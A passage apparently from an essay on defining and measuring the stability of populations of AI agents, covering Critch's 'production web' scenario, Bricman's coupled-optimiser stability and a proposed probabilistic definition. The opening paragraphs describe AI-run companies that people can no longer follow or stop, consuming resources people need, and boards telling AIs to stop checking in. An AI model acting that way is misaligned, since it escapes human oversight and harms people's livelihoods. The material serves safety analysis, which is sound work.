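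Critch's more serious example is the "production web", a network of companies that hand their decisions to AI because companies that don't are slower and fall behind. The companies trade more and more with each other, people can no longer follow or stop them, and they use up resources that people need to live. In one version of the story AI replaces managers first, in another it replaces engineers first, and in a third the banks automate instead of being bypassed. All three versions end the same way because competitive pressure works as a control loop that corrects departures from the path to that outcome. Critch concludes that repairing or shutting down particular AI systems may not be enough, and that people would also have to reduce the competitive pressure.

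Critics object that the systems in the story must be misaligned in the ordinary sense. An AI that really served a company's shareholders would not let them run out of food or oxygen, and it would warn the board long before that. Critch replies that alignment comes in degrees. A board that fears being overtaken may tell its AI to act faster and stop checking in, even though every board would prefer that all of them slow down. The critics answer that well-aligned AIs could help their owners negotiate such an agreement.

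The stories do not settle this dispute because they give no probability that such a process would form or that negotiation would fail. The shop example is enough for the question of how to define stability, because its capped prices would score well on any measure based only on whether a population returns to its earlier state.

Choosing good targets for each system does not fully solve the problem, because the process that produces the systems may be stable too. *(Structural) Stability of Coupled Optimizers* (Bricman, 2022) applies stability and structural stability to a stack of optimisers. A model changes the world, a training procedure changes the model, another process changes the training procedure, and people direct that process. Training is stable if it turns many different random starting models into good ones, and structurally stable if small changes to its settings make little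 difference.

Bricman suggests running such a process from many starting points and measuring how far apart the results are. He thinks close agreement might be slight evidence of a good result, because human values seem fairly stable over time and between cultures, while distorted versions of them would be unlikely to converge. This argument is weak, since many harmful customs have also lasted for centuries. Bricman recognises that if the stable result is bad, every run ends badly, and that a very stable process could lock in today's values when people would have wanted them to change.

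### A working definition

Policy documents have begun to include stability as a goal without specifying how to measure it. The 2026 Singapore Consensus is a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on AI agents lists "multi-agent stability" among ten principles, meaning resilience against failures that arise from interaction, such as poor coordination, feedback loops and cascades. Under this principle, developers should work out how errors could spread and set rules for how agents delegate tasks. Companies that use agents should test them together, even if each agent has passed its own tests.

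This advice is sound, and it rightly treats interaction as a separate source of danger. But it doesn't specify what quantity to measure, over what period, under which shocks, for what population size, or which state to preserve, so two companies could both claim to follow it while running very different risks. The companion report acknowledges a related gap in its controls, which do not deal with agents that work as built but pursue the wrong goals.

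The definition below is a synthesis. It takes the chosen region from survivability, the independence of size from scalable stability and the probability from escape times, but none of the works above states it in this form:

A population of optimising systems is stable if the probability that it leaves the safe set and cannot recover stays below a stated limit, however many systems join or leave. This probability applies to a stated period and stated shocks.

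In symbols, let τ be the first moment after which people can no longer bring the world back into the safe set within an agreed recovery time and without lasting damage. The population is stable if

P(τ ≤ T) < ε for every permitted N(t)

where T is the stated time, ε is the limit, and N(t) is the number of systems at time t.

"Beyond recovery" allows for mistakes that can be undone. If a price is £3 too high for ten minutes and the shop refunds the customers, the system has left the safe set but is not beyond recovery. A deleted database with no backup is beyond recovery, even if the agents start working normally again a second later.

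To cover learning, the state has to include the agents' rules, memory and permissions as well as the prices. An update is then a jump from one state to another, and a company that expects updates should list them among the shocks. The state becomes much larger and the probability harder to calculate, but a figure that leaves out learning would be valid only until the next update.

Requiring stability "however many" agents there are is a demanding standard. The shop can't meet it under its original rules, because 52 agents are always unstable, but it can if the agents divide a fixed influence. If a guarantee holds only up to some number of agents, the company should state that number in the claim and have a mechanism to enforce it. For example, "stable up to 40 agents" is useful if the shop's software prevents a forty-first from starting.

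The limit has to apply to the whole population, because thousands of shops that each meet it could together far exceed it.

### What someone would have to measure

To apply the definition, someone must first decide which states are safe, and measurement alone can't settle that. For a shop, the safe states are a range of prices. For a country, the list of what must be preserved might include working payment systems, hospitals and power grids, and people will disagree about what else belongs on it. The list should also include people's ability to change it, to guard against the lock-in that Bricman describes.

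The next requirement is a record of shocks that includes their sizes, how often they occur and how many agents each one reaches. A company could take this from its logs of outages, attacks, bad updates and sudden changes in demand. Shocks that reach every agent matter most, as the 50-agent shop illustrates, but each company has the fewest examples of these, so it would help if companies shared their records.

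The company then has to learn how the population responds as it grows. It can disturb small groups on purpose and time their recovery. In the shop, a shared error shrinks at a rate of 0.82 per hour with 10 agents, 0.62 with 20 and 0.22 with 40. A straight line through these points reaches zero at 51 agents, so the manager could find the limit without running an unstable group. Real agents may not follow a linear trend, and results from small groups can be misleading, as they were for short lines of cars in the cruise-control tests. The company should therefore repeat the test at each new size, and after any change in the model or in what the agents can see of each other's work.

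Recovery needs its own tests. A company that expects to restore its files in an hour may take much longer if the backup fails or the staff who know how to use it are busy with other incidents. A drill that disables many agents at once would measure recovery time under the conditions where an escape is most likely, with many things going wrong together.

The small probability itself is the hardest quantity to measure. Nobody can watch a population for centuries, so the estimate has to come from a model of the shocks and responses, perhaps with importance sampling. The model can be wrong about shocks that nobody has listed, so it is better to report a range than a single number, and to say which assumptions would move the result past the limit.

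Most of these measurements are possible now for one company's agents with a shared database. They are not possible for all the world's AI systems together, because no one has every company's logs or the authority to run the drills, and governments would have to agree on the safe set. The definition can still be used to identify what is missing from any claim that the whole population is stable.
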